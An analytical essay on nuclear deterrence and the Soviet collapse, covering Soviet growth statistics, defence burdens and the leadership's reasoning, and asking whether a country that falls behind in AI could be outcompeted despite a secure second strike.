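# The Soviet Collapse and the Limits of Nuclear Security: Can a State with a Secure Second Strike Still Be Outcompeted?

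## What a secure second strike protects, and what the Soviet case is said to show

A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union is usually said to have had one from about 1970 until it dissolved in December 1991. No foreign army invaded it during that time, but it fell further behind the United States in wealth and technology, gave up control of the Eastern European governments it had dominated since the Second World War, and broke up into fifteen countries.

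Historians have long argued about why the Soviet Union collapsed, and the case is now also used to think about artificial intelligence. Some people who work on AI expect it to raise economic growth sharply in whichever country leads in it. If they are right, a slower country could end up in something like the Soviet position, with its missiles intact while its rival's economy pulls ahead. Whether the missiles would help depends on what nuclear weapons protect and which threats they protect against.

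### How a second strike deters

The rest of this discussion depends on a distinction between defence and deterrence that the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz drew in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). Defence dissuades an attacker by making the attack hard to carry out. Deterrence dissuades by threatening punishment, even if the victim cannot stop the attack. Missiles kept for deterrence therefore don't have to stop an invading army, but enough of them must survive an attack to punish the attacker, and the attacker must believe that they will be fired.

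In Francis Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays on a classic work of nuclear theory, the political scientist Charles Glaser estimates that destroying somewhere from tens to a few hundred targets would essentially take down a large country's society. The United States and the Soviet Union each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. If an attacker destroyed 97 per cent of such a force, the remaining 300 warheads, at one per target, would still be about enough to ruin a large country. Strategists therefore worry less about the total number of warheads than about whether some part of the force is certain to survive.

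States protect the nuclear forces they would need for retaliation by hiding, moving or burying them. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described these methods on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Submarines are the hardest to find, because seawater blocks radar almost completely and modern boats are very quiet in a noisy ocean. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be fatal for the attacker. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which crews can drive in short bursts at night or under cloud and park in tunnels or beneath netting. Silos are fixed, usually in places the enemy knows, and rely on hardening against blast. A disarming first strike, which leaves the victim unable to retaliate, would have to succeed against all of these at nearly the same moment, and nobody can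 rehearse it.

Retaliation also needs an order, so an attacker might target the command system instead. States bury some command bunkers as deep as 700 metres, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. The attacker's remaining option is missile defence good enough to stop the missiles that survive.

Waltz argued that a state that is falling behind can still destroy its rival's cities with dated missiles, provided that they survive and get through. Missiles do not have to fight each other, as battleships did when the British *Dreadnought* made older ones obsolete in 1906. Waltz allowed one exception, a breakthrough in missile defence. A second strike therefore looks like good value for the poorer side, and Waltz (1990) used the phrase "security at reasonable cost" in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*.

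### The nuclear revolution in two strengths

The nuclear revolution is the thesis that mutual vulnerability to retaliation makes major war irrational and military superiority far less useful. The Soviet case bears very differently on the weak and strong versions of this thesis. The weak version holds that nuclear powers will not attack each other's core interests. These are the things a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to keep, above all its territory and the survival of its government. The strong version adds that military superiority also loses its political value, so the status quo becomes easy to keep.

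Waltz's 1981 text contains almost all of the weak version. He argued that states are unlikely to run major risks for minor gains, and that a state defending its own territory will ordinarily care more about it than the state trying to annex it. He also went some way towards the strong version, since he thought that differences in the number of warheads "mean little within wide ranges". But he did not claim that nuclear weapons preserve a country's rank. He wrote that great powers owe their strength to their "immense resources" as well as their nuclear weapons, and that relations between states mostly carry on as before once they acquire the bomb.

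The main text for the strong version is Robert Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), which the essays in Gavin's roundtable reassess. Jervis started from a condition in which neither superpower can strike first and remove the other's ability to retaliate. In a passage that both Glaser and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald quote, he wrote that if nuclear weapons have the influence the theory says they should, the superpowers will stay at peace and crises will be rare. Neither side will press its advantages to the limit, and "the status quo will be relatively easy to maintain". The outcomes of disputes will depend little on either the nuclear or the conventional balance.

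The book came out in the year that the Soviet position in Eastern Europe collapsed. Taken literally, its prediction about the status quo failed within months. That reading is probably unfair to Jervis, who was writing about what one superpower could get from the other under the threat of war. Both balances he named are military, and the passage does not mention the economic balance. Winter-Levy made the claim more broadly on 80,000 Hours, saying that resolve decides contests between nuclear states more than weapons, resources or a stronger economy do. An argument from the Soviet collapse has to refute this broader claim, but even Winter-Levy was talking about contests in which one state tries to coerce another.

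Another difficulty, which Tannenwald raises, is that leaders of nuclear states have often behaved as though they did not believe the theory. They maintained large conventional armies, and American presidents kept seeking nuclear superiority or a missile shield. Jervis's explanation was that people still thought in pre-nuclear terms. In the Soviet case, it matters a good deal whether leaders believed they were safe, since a government that doubts its deterrent will keep paying for more arms. Austin Long, in the same collection, asks why the Soviet Union felt deeply insecure from about 1979 to 1989 despite having tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Part of his answer is that its second strike was less secure than Jervis assumed.

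### From parity to December 1991

A state can have a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, long before its arsenal reaches parity with its rival's. The Soviet Union reached rough parity around 1970. According to the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Soviet leaders did not feel ready to discuss arms limits until they had caught up, so the agreements had to wait for the 1970s. Most of the later dates below come from Thomas Blanton's essay *The End of the Cold War*.

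- 1972: The superpowers sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limits missile defences and so writes mutual vulnerability into law.
- December 1979: Soviet troops invade Afghanistan.
- 1981: Poland's communist government imposes martial law to suppress Solidarity, a movement that one Pole in six had joined.
- March 1985: Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader.
- 7 December 1988: Gorbachev announces unilateral military cuts at the United Nations.
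- 4 June 1989: Solidarity routs the Communists in Poland's elections. By the end of the summer Poland has a non-communist prime minister.
- 6 July 1989: Gorbachev tells the Council of Europe that he rules out force between the alliances or within them.
- 9 November 1989: The Berlin Wall opens.
- October 1990: Germany reunifies inside NATO.
- August 1991: Hard-line officials attempt a coup in Moscow and fail.
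- 8 December 1991: The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declare that the Soviet Union has ceased to exist.
- 25 December 1991: The Soviet flag comes down over the Kremlin.

In summary, the sequence looks more inevitable than it was. Blanton uses the British historian Timothy Garton Ash's phrase "retrospective determinism" for the habit of assuming that things had to turn out as they did. On the day Poles voted Solidarity in, the Chinese government sent tanks against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square. Moscow also had tanks near Warsaw, but it kept them in barracks. The reasons are still disputed, and proposed explanations include Western pressure, economic weakness and the "new thinking" of Gorbachev's circle.

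### What the Soviet Union lost, and what it kept

Being outcompeted means losing to a rival without being attacked. An outcompeted state may fall behind in output or technology, withdraw from positions abroad, collapse, or become subject to the rival. The first three happened to the Soviet Union, but it did not become subject to the United States.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, whom Blanton quotes, called Gorbachev's United Nations speech an astounding "statement of surrender", but he meant ideological surrender. Russia, the main successor state, kept its own government and ended up with the Soviet nuclear arsenal. In 1981, Waltz put American output at about twice the Soviet level. Winter-Levy now puts the American economy at about fifteen times Russia's and still sees firm limits on what Washington can make Moscow do. Russia has not become subject to the United States even though the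 gap has widened, partly because Russia is a smaller country than the Soviet Union was.

The weapons did not prevent the other three because a deterrent threat has to be directed at someone and concern something they could choose not to do. No single American act made the Soviet economy fall behind. In Eastern Europe, Polish voters and East German crowds were bringing down communist governments, and a nuclear threat against Washington would not have stopped them. As for the collapse of the state itself, Waltz had considered struggles for power inside nuclear countries, including a possible Soviet succession crisis, and asked "Who would they aim at?" because he doubted that the weapons would be any use to the contenders.

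The Soviet state lost its territory and its government, both of which count as core interests, but no rival attacked either. The collapse therefore does not contradict the weak version of the nuclear revolution, which concerns only attacks on those interests. Waltz did not claim that a nuclear state would always survive.

Recent writing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, makes a similar distinction between reach and survival. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if nuclear deterrence holds, the country that loses the race to AGI will lose its power to police the world but keep its ability to defend its own territory, so it would not become subject to the winner. They do not discuss the possibility that the loser might break up from within, as the Soviet Union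 did.

### The argument for AI, reconstructed

Few writers on AI draw directly on the Soviet collapse, and those who do are making other points. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey comes closest to a full treatment. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) observes that the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off, even though it had plenty of scientists and had built its own answer to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow. Officials in the capital directed the work there, while American engineers changed jobs and tried many things at once. Frey concludes that central control suits catching up but fails at the frontier, and he applies this to both China and the large American technology companies. His argument helps explain who might fall behind, but he doesn't address what a nuclear arsenal could do for them afterwards.

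Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats the Soviet collapse as something to aim for. In his 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that join, until its adversaries do better by giving up the contest than by continuing it. He calls the outcome he hopes for an "eternal 1991". This is very close to the argument examined here, since the rival concedes without a war, but Amodei mentions 1991 only in passing and does not discuss what a nuclear-armed rival might do to avoid conceding.

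Other authors cite different history. Ferguson compares the present to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and to the Cuban missile crisis. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the Gulf War, in which a coalition with better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army in 100 hours. He expects the leader's economy to far outgrow its rivals' within a decade at most, but in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he also expects the leader to be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. The Soviet comparison is more troubling in one respect, since it suggests that a state that falls behind could lose even if its deterrent still works.

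None of these writers sets out that argument in full, so the following version is a reconstruction. Each premise is tested in at least one later section.

1. The Soviet arsenal was secure. See "Whether the Soviet arsenal was secure, and what it cost".
2. The Soviet Union lost anyway. The dates are not in doubt, but whether they show a failure of nuclear security is. See "The view that the arsenal did its job and made retreat safe".
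3. The economic superiority of its rival was a main cause. See "The view that economic decline forced the Soviet retreat" and, against it, "The view that domestic politics, not a richer rival, ended the Soviet state".
4. AI could open a larger gap, and sooner. See "The view that AI could let one country outgrow a nuclear-armed rival" and "Whether an AI lead would compound or spread".
5. So a nuclear arsenal would not save the laggard. See "The view that nuclear weapons still limit what a richer rival can get" and "Whether a nuclear power would accept being outgrown within a few years".

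Premise 1 needs a counterpart for the future, because the argument also assumes that the laggard's weapons will stay secure. This assumption is disputed. Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another. The political scientist James Fearon contends that AGI will not overturn mutual vulnerability, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Premise 4 is also disputed. Economists who see AI as one more general technology expect rivals to copy it and catch up. A report from the research organisation RAND contrasts that expectation with the possibility that an early leader could entrench itself permanently.

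The conclusion also claims more than the premises support. If "save" means save from falling behind or from losing a sphere of influence, the Soviet precedent is at least relevant, but it offers no example of subjection. The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the laggard's leaders would behave roughly as Gorbachev did and let the losses happen. Gorbachev had years to get used to the idea, and he faced an American president who took care not to gloat when the Berlin Wall opened. A government that saw the same decline coming within two or three years, with AGI in its rival's hands, might decide to use its arsenal as a threat while the threat still had some force.

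## The view that economic decline forced the Soviet retreat

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) make the fullest argument that the Soviet Union pulled back because it could no longer afford its position. They ask why Moscow chose retrenchment, cutting foreign commitments and military spending to fit its reduced means, instead of trying to carry on as before. They argue that the new ideas in Gorbachev's circle, which many scholars credit for the retreat, won support when they did because the economy was failing, and that officials who disliked those ideas mostly went along with the same policy.

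They count only economic costs as material pressure, so nuclear weapons get little more than a footnote, as a margin of safety that made retrenchment easier to accept. They also try to explain only the change in foreign policy in the later 1980s, leaving aside the breakup of the Soviet state. Their evidence therefore bears directly on the retreat abroad but only indirectly on the collapse.

### Three measures of one slowdown

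Soviet growth began to slow around 1960. All the estimates, including the official Soviet one, show a long decline in growth, but they differ on how fast the economy had been growing and how far the rate fell. *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison 2002) compares three series. The official series and the one by Grigorii Khanin, a Russian economist who attacked the official numbers in the 1980s, measure net material product, which leaves out final services. The third is the CIA's estimate of gross national product, based on reworked Soviet data.

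| Average annual growth, per cent | Official | Khanin | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 1960–65 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 1965–70 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1970–75 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1975–80 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1980–85 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1985–87 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Khanin and the CIA both estimate that growth averaged 3.8 per cent a year over the whole period, but Khanin's estimates are higher than the CIA's at the start and much lower at the end. On his figures, output per head had practically stopped rising by the early 1980s.

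Brooks and Wohlforth see a break in the mid-1970s, when a gradual slowdown turned into a more serious decline. Khanin's column fits this well, with growth dropping from 3.2 to 1.0 per cent, but the bigger drop in the CIA column comes around 1970. The historian Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, raises a similar objection to Brooks and Wohlforth's own charts, which seem to him to show the decline starting in the late 1960s. The difference of a few years matters because Brooks and Wohlforth's account of when Soviet leaders reacted depends on the date.

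Growth rates also understate the trouble. Soviet goods were so poorly made and maintained that they needed constant replacement, and some of what statisticians counted as output was useless. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, most economists suspect that a Soviet-type economy with measured growth of 3 per cent was in fact stagnant. Other indicators worsened at about the same time. Male life expectancy fell from 67 years in 1964 to about 62 in 1982, which was extraordinary for an industrial country in peacetime.

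The size of the Soviet economy is harder to estimate than its growth. Brooks and Wohlforth use a CIA estimate that Soviet output peaked at 57 per cent of American output in 1970, but they warn that even the agency's own economists criticised it as too high. Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, cites a 1984 CIA estimate that put the peak at 58 per cent in 1975, followed by a fall to 55 per cent by the early 1980s, and a later estimate by the economic historian Angus Maddison that put the peak at about 45 per cent. Harrison lists estimates of Soviet income per head in the 1980s that range from 12 to 57 per cent of the American level, mostly because the estimators disagreed about how much to mark down Soviet goods for poor quality and scarcity.

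Senator Moynihan, who interpreted Gorbachev's United Nations speech as a surrender, also accused the CIA of overstating the size of the Soviet economy about threefold. Trachtenberg thinks the evidence for this is weak, since an economy that small could not have built the Soviet armed forces. He thinks the CIA's figures were probably too high, but by much less, and that their trend is more reliable than their level. The argument that economic decline forced the retreat depends mainly on the trend. A lower level would, if anything, strengthen it, because a smaller economy would have been supporting the same armed forces.

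### Why growth slowed

The evidence that an arms race with a richer country wrecked the Soviet economy is weak, which complicates the case for American wealth as the cause of the retreat. In 1964 CIA analysts blamed the Soviet slowdown on a jump in military spending, but by 1970 they had changed their minds. They then estimated that defence had taken about 15 per cent of national output during the Korean War, when growth was fast, and about 9 per cent through the 1960s, when growth was slowing. Investment's share had meanwhile risen from about 23 to 27 per cent. The agency later raised its estimates of the defence burden for all these years, but the burden was still heavier in the 1950s. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, likewise find only some evidence that defence spending contributed modestly to the decline.

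The explanation that Western economists settled on in the 1960s, which Trachtenberg reconstructs, starts from simple growth accounting:

growth of output = a × growth of capital + (1 − a) × growth of labour + growth of productivity

Here *a* is the weight of capital in production, and productivity means any growth that extra machines and workers don't account for. Soviet planners had relied on adding machines and workers. By the mid-1960s they were running out of underemployed peasants and women outside the workforce, and demographers expected the working-age population to grow by only about 1 per cent a year, so planners had to rely on adding capital. But Abram Bergson, the Harvard economist who led the field, pointed out that capital cannot outgrow output indefinitely if investment stays at a fixed share of output. To keep capital growing faster than output, planners would have had to keep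 raising the investment share, leaving a smaller share for consumers.

Once capital and output grow at the same rate, output growth equals labour growth plus productivity growth divided by (1 − *a*). The CIA calculated in 1967 that productivity growth had fallen from 2.8 per cent a year in the late 1950s to 0.6 per cent in the early 1960s. If *a* is one third, a common assumption, the lower figure gives long-run output growth of about 1.9 per cent a year. The CIA later estimated similar growth for 1975 to 1985, but the match is partly luck because productivity growth continued to worsen.

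Japan and South Korea also grew by accumulating capital, but they did not stall in the same way. Trying to explain the difference, Easterly and Fischer found that between 1960 and 1989 the Soviet Union had the worst growth in the world, given how much it invested in equipment and education. They argued that Soviet industry was bad at substituting machines for workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it equals 1, an extra 1 per cent of capital always adds the same percentage to output. If it is lower, the gain shrinks as capital per worker rises. For example, if the elasticity is 0.4, close to their original estimate, and 1 per cent more capital at first adds 0.5 per cent to output, the same increase adds only about 0.26 per cent after capital per worker has doubled and about 0.11 per cent after it has quadrupled.

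Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in the statistical model behind this result, and correcting it changed the findings substantially. In the original model, technical progress held steady for decades, so weak returns on capital explained the whole slowdown. In the corrected model, technical progress falls from decade to decade and is about zero by the 1980s. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism and said that a modified model still showed low substitution. Harrison separately questioned the low elasticity because it implied implausible returns on Soviet capital in earlier years. Weak returns on capital and slowing technical progress probably both contributed to the decline, but their effects can't be cleanly separated using these statistics.

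On either account, the causes of the decline were mostly domestic. A factory manager who beat the plan revealed spare capacity and got a higher target the next year, so managers hid machines and workers. Ministries took the profits of good firms and covered the losses of bad ones. The United States did not create these problems, but Soviet results looked poor compared with its own, and it led the alliance that Moscow had to spend money to match.

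### The arithmetic of a one-point gap

In the decade before Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew on average about 1 percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one, on the CIA's figures. The effect on relative size is easy to work out. Each year the Soviet economy ends up about 1 per cent smaller compared with the American one, so after *t* years a country that started at 57 per cent stands at

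57 × 0.99^t per cent

At this rate, relative size falls to about 52 per cent after ten years and about 47 per cent after twenty, and it takes roughly 70 years to halve. A Soviet Union that began to decline in 1970 would have reached half its peak relative size around 2040.

The decline was very slow, and Moscow had been much further behind earlier. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, put income per head in the Russian Empire at 35 per cent of the American level in 1860 and 22 per cent in 1913. On Harrison's figures, the Soviet Union rose from 20 per cent in 1929 to 38 per cent in the mid-1970s, then fell to 32 per cent in 1989. Stalin took control of Eastern Europe when the Soviet Union was far poorer relative to America than it was under Gorbachev.

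Brooks and Wohlforth reply that gaps of this size have frightened great powers before. Between 1893 and 1913 Britain's growth lagged Germany's by an average of 0.8 points a year, and the British elite fell into prolonged self-doubt. Britain then cut its commitments and sought better relations with its rivals, including Germany. The 0.8-point figure is slightly inconsistent with their report that Britain grew by 56 per cent over the same period and Germany by 90 per cent, which implies a gap of about 1 point. So Britain's relative decline was probably about as fast as the Soviet one. But the Soviet growth rate fell much more abruptly, halving between 1975 and 1980, while Britain's took a generation to fall that far.

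If Britain declined about as fast as the Soviet Union but kept its empire for decades longer, something other than the speed of decline must have made it harder on Moscow. Brooks and Wohlforth offer four reasons.

The Soviet Union had a single rival. Britain could hope that Germany, America and Russia would use some of the power they gained at its expense against one another. The Soviet Union could not, because the other large advanced economies were all on the American side. Trachtenberg cites CIA figures in which the United States and its allies out-produced the Warsaw Pact by about three to one in 1960, 1970 and 1980. Measured by blocs, the Soviet side roughly held its position over those twenty years but failed to gain ground.

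That failure mattered because the Soviet Union was the challenger. A leading state can lose ground for a long time and still lead, as the United States did while Europe and Japan recovered from the war. A challenger that was never close to first place has to keep gaining, or its claim to the role looks unconvincing. In 1961 the Soviet party programme had promised to pass the United States in production per head within the decade. If the Soviet economy had kept growing 1 point faster than the American economy from its peak of 57 per cent of US output, it would have caught up in about 56 years, but if it had grown 1 point slower, it would never have done so. Output on these two paths differs little for the first ten years, but the difference mattered greatly to a government that justified present hardship by future abundance.

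Harrison argues that the rapid growth of the 1950s was largely a delayed recovery from the war and would have ended whatever the planners did. Soviet leaders mistook it for the normal growth rate of a socialist economy and blamed policy when growth slowed.

### The cost of the empire

The third reason is that Moscow was already overstretched. The dominant power usually carries the heavier imperial costs, but in the Cold War the challenger did. Brooks and Wohlforth put Soviet defence spending in the early 1980s at 15 to 20 per cent of output and roughly 40 per cent of the state budget. The 15 per cent estimate is the CIA's, and the 20 per cent estimate is based on the share of the workforce in the defence sector. Brooks and Wohlforth reckon the Soviet defence burden was at least four times the American one. Some of the difference is due to the smaller Soviet economy, since a country with 57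 per cent of its rival's output must devote 1.75 times as large a share of it to spend the same amount.

A rough calculation shows how slow growth turned this into a squeeze. It assumes that Soviet military spending had to grow as fast as the American economy, at 2.8 per cent a year, to keep the balance steady. If the Soviet economy grew at 1.8 per cent a year, the CIA's figure, a defence burden that started at 15 per cent of output would reach about 16.5 per cent by the end of the decade, and the increase in military spending would use up about a quarter of the growth in output. With Khanin's figure of 0.6 per cent, the increase would use up about three quarters of that growth, or all of it if the burden started at 20 per cent, leaving no additional output for consumers or new factories.

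The pressure came more from the Soviet economy's very slow growth than from the 1-point gap. A country that fell behind in AI might instead have normal growth at home but face a rival whose spending was growing much faster than its own.

The allies in Eastern Europe had also become expensive. Moscow sent them oil, gas and raw materials, which cost more to extract each year as the easy deposits ran out. In return it got manufactured goods, most of them worse than what the same materials could have bought on the world market. After the Polish crisis of 1980–81, it financed large subsidised loans to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria. East European growth fell from an average of 3.2 per cent a year in the 1970s to 0.9 per cent in 1981–85. Randall Stone concluded that the subsidies "were becoming an intolerable burden" by the mid-1980s, in what Brooks and Wohlforth consider the best-researched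 study of trade within the bloc. At a summit of the bloc's trade organisation in 1984, the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, publicly told the allies to meet their economic responsibilities.

Foreign aid took perhaps another 2 per cent of output. The CIA estimated that the total cost of the Soviet Union's global position more than doubled between 1970 and 1982. Some positions abroad that had once looked like gains now cost more than they were worth.

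### Computers and a closed bloc

The fourth reason is that the Soviet Union was falling behind in electronics. In 1987 it produced 51,000 personal computers, while the United States produced 8,668,000, about 170 times as many. Soviet officers still had confidence in their existing weapons but worried about the next generation, which would depend on microelectronics. General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of staff, recalled a plan for a crash programme in electronics on the scale of the earlier one for nuclear weapons.

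Moscow had closed similar gaps before by concentrating its best scientists and a great deal of money on one military problem. But it built its thermonuclear weapons and missiles this way in the 1950s, when the economy was at its strongest. By the 1980s the military already took most of the research budget. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that it got 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles the country spent on science. Higher spending was also producing less. The number of foreign patents granted to Soviet scientists fell by almost 11 per cent between 1981 and 1985.

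The Soviet Union had lagged in technology for decades, but Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the lag became so alarming when it did because Western firms changed how they worked. In the late 1970s new technology became so expensive and risky to develop that large companies began to share the work with competitors, and cheaper transport and communications let them spread production over many countries. In one survey of information technology and biotechnology, new alliances between firms rose from an average of 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in 1984–87. By many estimates, more than 90 per cent of such alliances linked firms in Western Europe, Japan and North America. The value of what was made abroad for American companies rose from about $49 billion in 1972 to $356 billion in 1987.

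As Brooks and Wohlforth put it, globalisation "took sides in the Cold War". The industries spreading across borders fastest included computers, electronics, aerospace and new materials, on which modern weapons depend. The Soviet bloc had almost no part in this spread and had to make nearly all its key components itself.

Russia had usually responded to a technological lag by isolating the country and restricting consumption further. Gorbachev began similarly, trying to move innovations from the defence industry into the civilian economy and to build closer production links with the socialist allies. By 1987 both attempts had failed. The defence industry owed its success to taking the best of everything from the civilian sector, and none of the allies had technology to match the West's. Buying or stealing Western technology had not been enough either, because Soviet industry struggled to absorb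 it. In 1987 the government legalised direct foreign investment for the first time since the 1920s, and in December 1988 it allowed foreigners to own a majority of a joint venture.

Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc for security reasons, so better access to Western technology depended on a milder foreign policy. In December 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, "We cannot continue to be isolated." This part of the argument explains why Moscow tried to join the world economy while it was cutting its commitments, which slow growth alone does not explain. However, the figures are about Western firms and don't measure how much the Soviet Union lost by being outside the world economy. Brooks and Wohlforth infer a large loss from the overlap with military industries, which is reasonable,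 but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence on growth and defence.

### What Soviet leaders saw

Decline can affect policy only if leaders notice it, and plenty of evidence shows that Soviet leaders did. The historian Mark Kramer found Politburo transcripts from 1980 onwards full of worried remarks about the country's relative power. Vadim Medvedev, a member of Gorbachev's Politburo, recalled the working assumption that industrial growth had stopped by the early 1980s and that real incomes had fallen. That assumption is closer to Khanin's view than to the official one.

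On 4 October 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union had to prevent the next round of the arms race. Otherwise, he warned, it would be drawn into a contest it would lose, "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". He expected Japan and West Germany to add their strength to America's soon. He was speaking privately to colleagues who knew the budget, and his statements about the military burden in these years match later estimates fairly well.

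But Gorbachev was a reformer, and reformers may have seen a crisis because they already wanted change. Brooks and Wohlforth test this by looking at officials who had not wanted change. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, joined the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. Asked later whether the Soviet Union had needed to get out of the Cold War, he said "Absolutely" and explained that it lacked the power to oppose all of NATO's prosperous members. Akhromeev, who killed himself after the coup failed, had written that by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had exhausted its economic means of confronting the United States. Igor Belousov, who ran the Military-Industrial Commission, told colleagues during negotiations on strategic arms that "we need START like we need bread and water". Even Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for the defence industry and a fierce critic of the concessions, raised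 his estimate of the defence burden from under 12 per cent of output to as much as 15 when a fellow conservative pressed him.

Most of the men who blamed Gorbachev for destroying the country did not say that it could have carried on, though they had every reason to. That makes it harder to discount these accounts as hindsight.

The old guard's agreement was fairly general. Brooks and Wohlforth claim only that its members saw the same constraints and did nothing substantial to stop the change of course. Many fought particular concessions, and some may have kept quiet because others were already doing the unpopular work. They could also accept that military spending had to fall without accepting a united Germany in NATO.

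### If they saw it early, why did they wait?

Kramer raised the most awkward objection to this view. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko also knew about the economic decline, and in his view none of them would have considered what Gorbachev did. If leaders who knew about the same decline chose such different policies, the decline can't have been decisive.

Trachtenberg makes the timing look even odder, because Soviet leaders had known about the economy's problems for much longer than Brooks and Wohlforth suppose. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin described most of the planning system's defects in a public speech in 1965. The Academy of Sciences gave him a report on the problems in 1968, and Brezhnev discussed them at length with the Central Committee in 1972 and 1973. Andropov, who had run the KGB, trusted the CIA's figures more than his own government's.

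One answer to Kramer is that the retreat began earlier than it seems. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that the leaders before Gorbachev capped the growth of military spending and decided against invading Poland. Trachtenberg goes further. At the Politburo meeting of 10 December 1981, three days before martial law, Andropov said that Soviet troops would not go in, and that if Solidarity took control of Poland, "that's the way it will be". He cited the risk of Western economic sanctions as one reason, and none of his colleagues contradicted him. On this reading, Moscow had given up on holding Eastern Europe by force eight years before the Berlin Wall opened, partly for economic reasons. Kramer treats Andropov's remark as an anomaly. The Polish government's crackdown succeeded, so the Politburo never had to show whether it would have stayed out.

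The other answer is that leaders need time to learn that a decline is permanent. Wohlforth (2000), in *Ideology and the Cold War*, notes that Gorbachev also began conventionally. He planned to increase military spending, tried to end the war in Afghanistan by escalating it, and expected faster growth to pay for everything. He turned to deep cuts only after this had failed. Each further year of stagnation made it harder to believe the slump was temporary, so decline in 1988, after two rounds of failed remedies, was much worse than decline in 1980. This account of how governments behave is sensible but difficult to test. Brooks and Wohlforth admit that nobody has settled how long the delay between decline and response must be before it counts against their argument.

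Wohlforth also considers Moscow's options as a declining power, which were to lash out to reverse the decline, hold on to what it had, or appease its rival and retrench. He thinks a rational challenger that knows it is much weaker won't start a war, especially a nuclear one. Holding on by force would have kept some weak allies but led to tighter sanctions and a more united West. East Germany was nearly bankrupt by November 1989 and needed Western credit, which a crackdown would have cut off. Retrenchment was therefore the most likely choice, though he does not say it was the only possible one.

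The word "forced" fits some parts of the retreat better than others. Harrison argues that the economy Gorbachev inherited in 1985 was "not yet a hopeless case", because most people lived adequately, the budget deficit was small, and the slowdown had stopped in 1983 after Andropov tightened discipline. This is a little generous, since his own table shows output per head rising by 2.2 per cent in 1983, then by 0.4 per cent, and then not at all. Wohlforth thinks the budget was already a serious constraint by 1985. But the worst of the financial crisis came later. The deficit rose from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988 and 14 per cent in 1990, partly because of Gorbachev's attempt to accelerate growth.

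As late as 1988, Gorbachev's advisers hoped that NATO and the Warsaw Pact would both dissolve and leave the Soviet Union as one of two superpowers in a less divided world. They gave up that hope between 1989 and 1991, as the Soviet government was running out of money. Long-term decline relative to the United States explains well why Moscow wanted a cheaper foreign policy by 1986, but a budget crisis only a few years old did at least as much to shape the terms it accepted in 1990.

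## The view that the arsenal did its job and made retreat safe

In 1990 Gorbachev let a united Germany join NATO. The Soviet Union had won its position in East Germany in a war that killed about 27 million of its people, and Soviet leaders had long treated their Eastern European allies as a buffer against another invasion from the west. A shortage of money explains why Gorbachev wanted a cheaper foreign policy, but it explains less well why he could give up that buffer without expecting another invasion like Germany's in 1941.

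One answer is that the Soviet Union no longer needed its belt of Eastern European satellites, because nobody could safely invade a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, whatever happened in Warsaw or Berlin. On this reading, deterrence succeeded because the arsenal protected the country from attack when it was weakest and made retreat safe enough to try.

### An attack that never came

According to *New Nuclear Age Beyond Deterrence*, the central idea of deterrence theory is that states with survivable nuclear weapons are unlikely to be conquered. No foreign army crossed the Soviet border in 1991. Russia had fallen apart once before, without nuclear weapons, and other countries sent in troops. In early 1918, a few months after the Bolsheviks seized power, German troops advanced deep into the former Russian Empire, and under the treaty of Brest-Litovsk the new government gave up Ukraine,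 Finland and the Baltic and Polish provinces. British, French, American and Japanese forces landed at Russian ports. Romania took Bessarabia, and in 1920 a Polish army captured Kyiv.

This comparison probably gives deterrence too much credit, because deterrence can only prevent attacks that someone would otherwise have made. Germany was already at war with Russia in 1918, while in 1991 it is hard to name a government that wanted to invade. On 1 August 1991 the American president, George Bush, went to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", which a rival hoping to carve up the Soviet Union would have had little reason to do.

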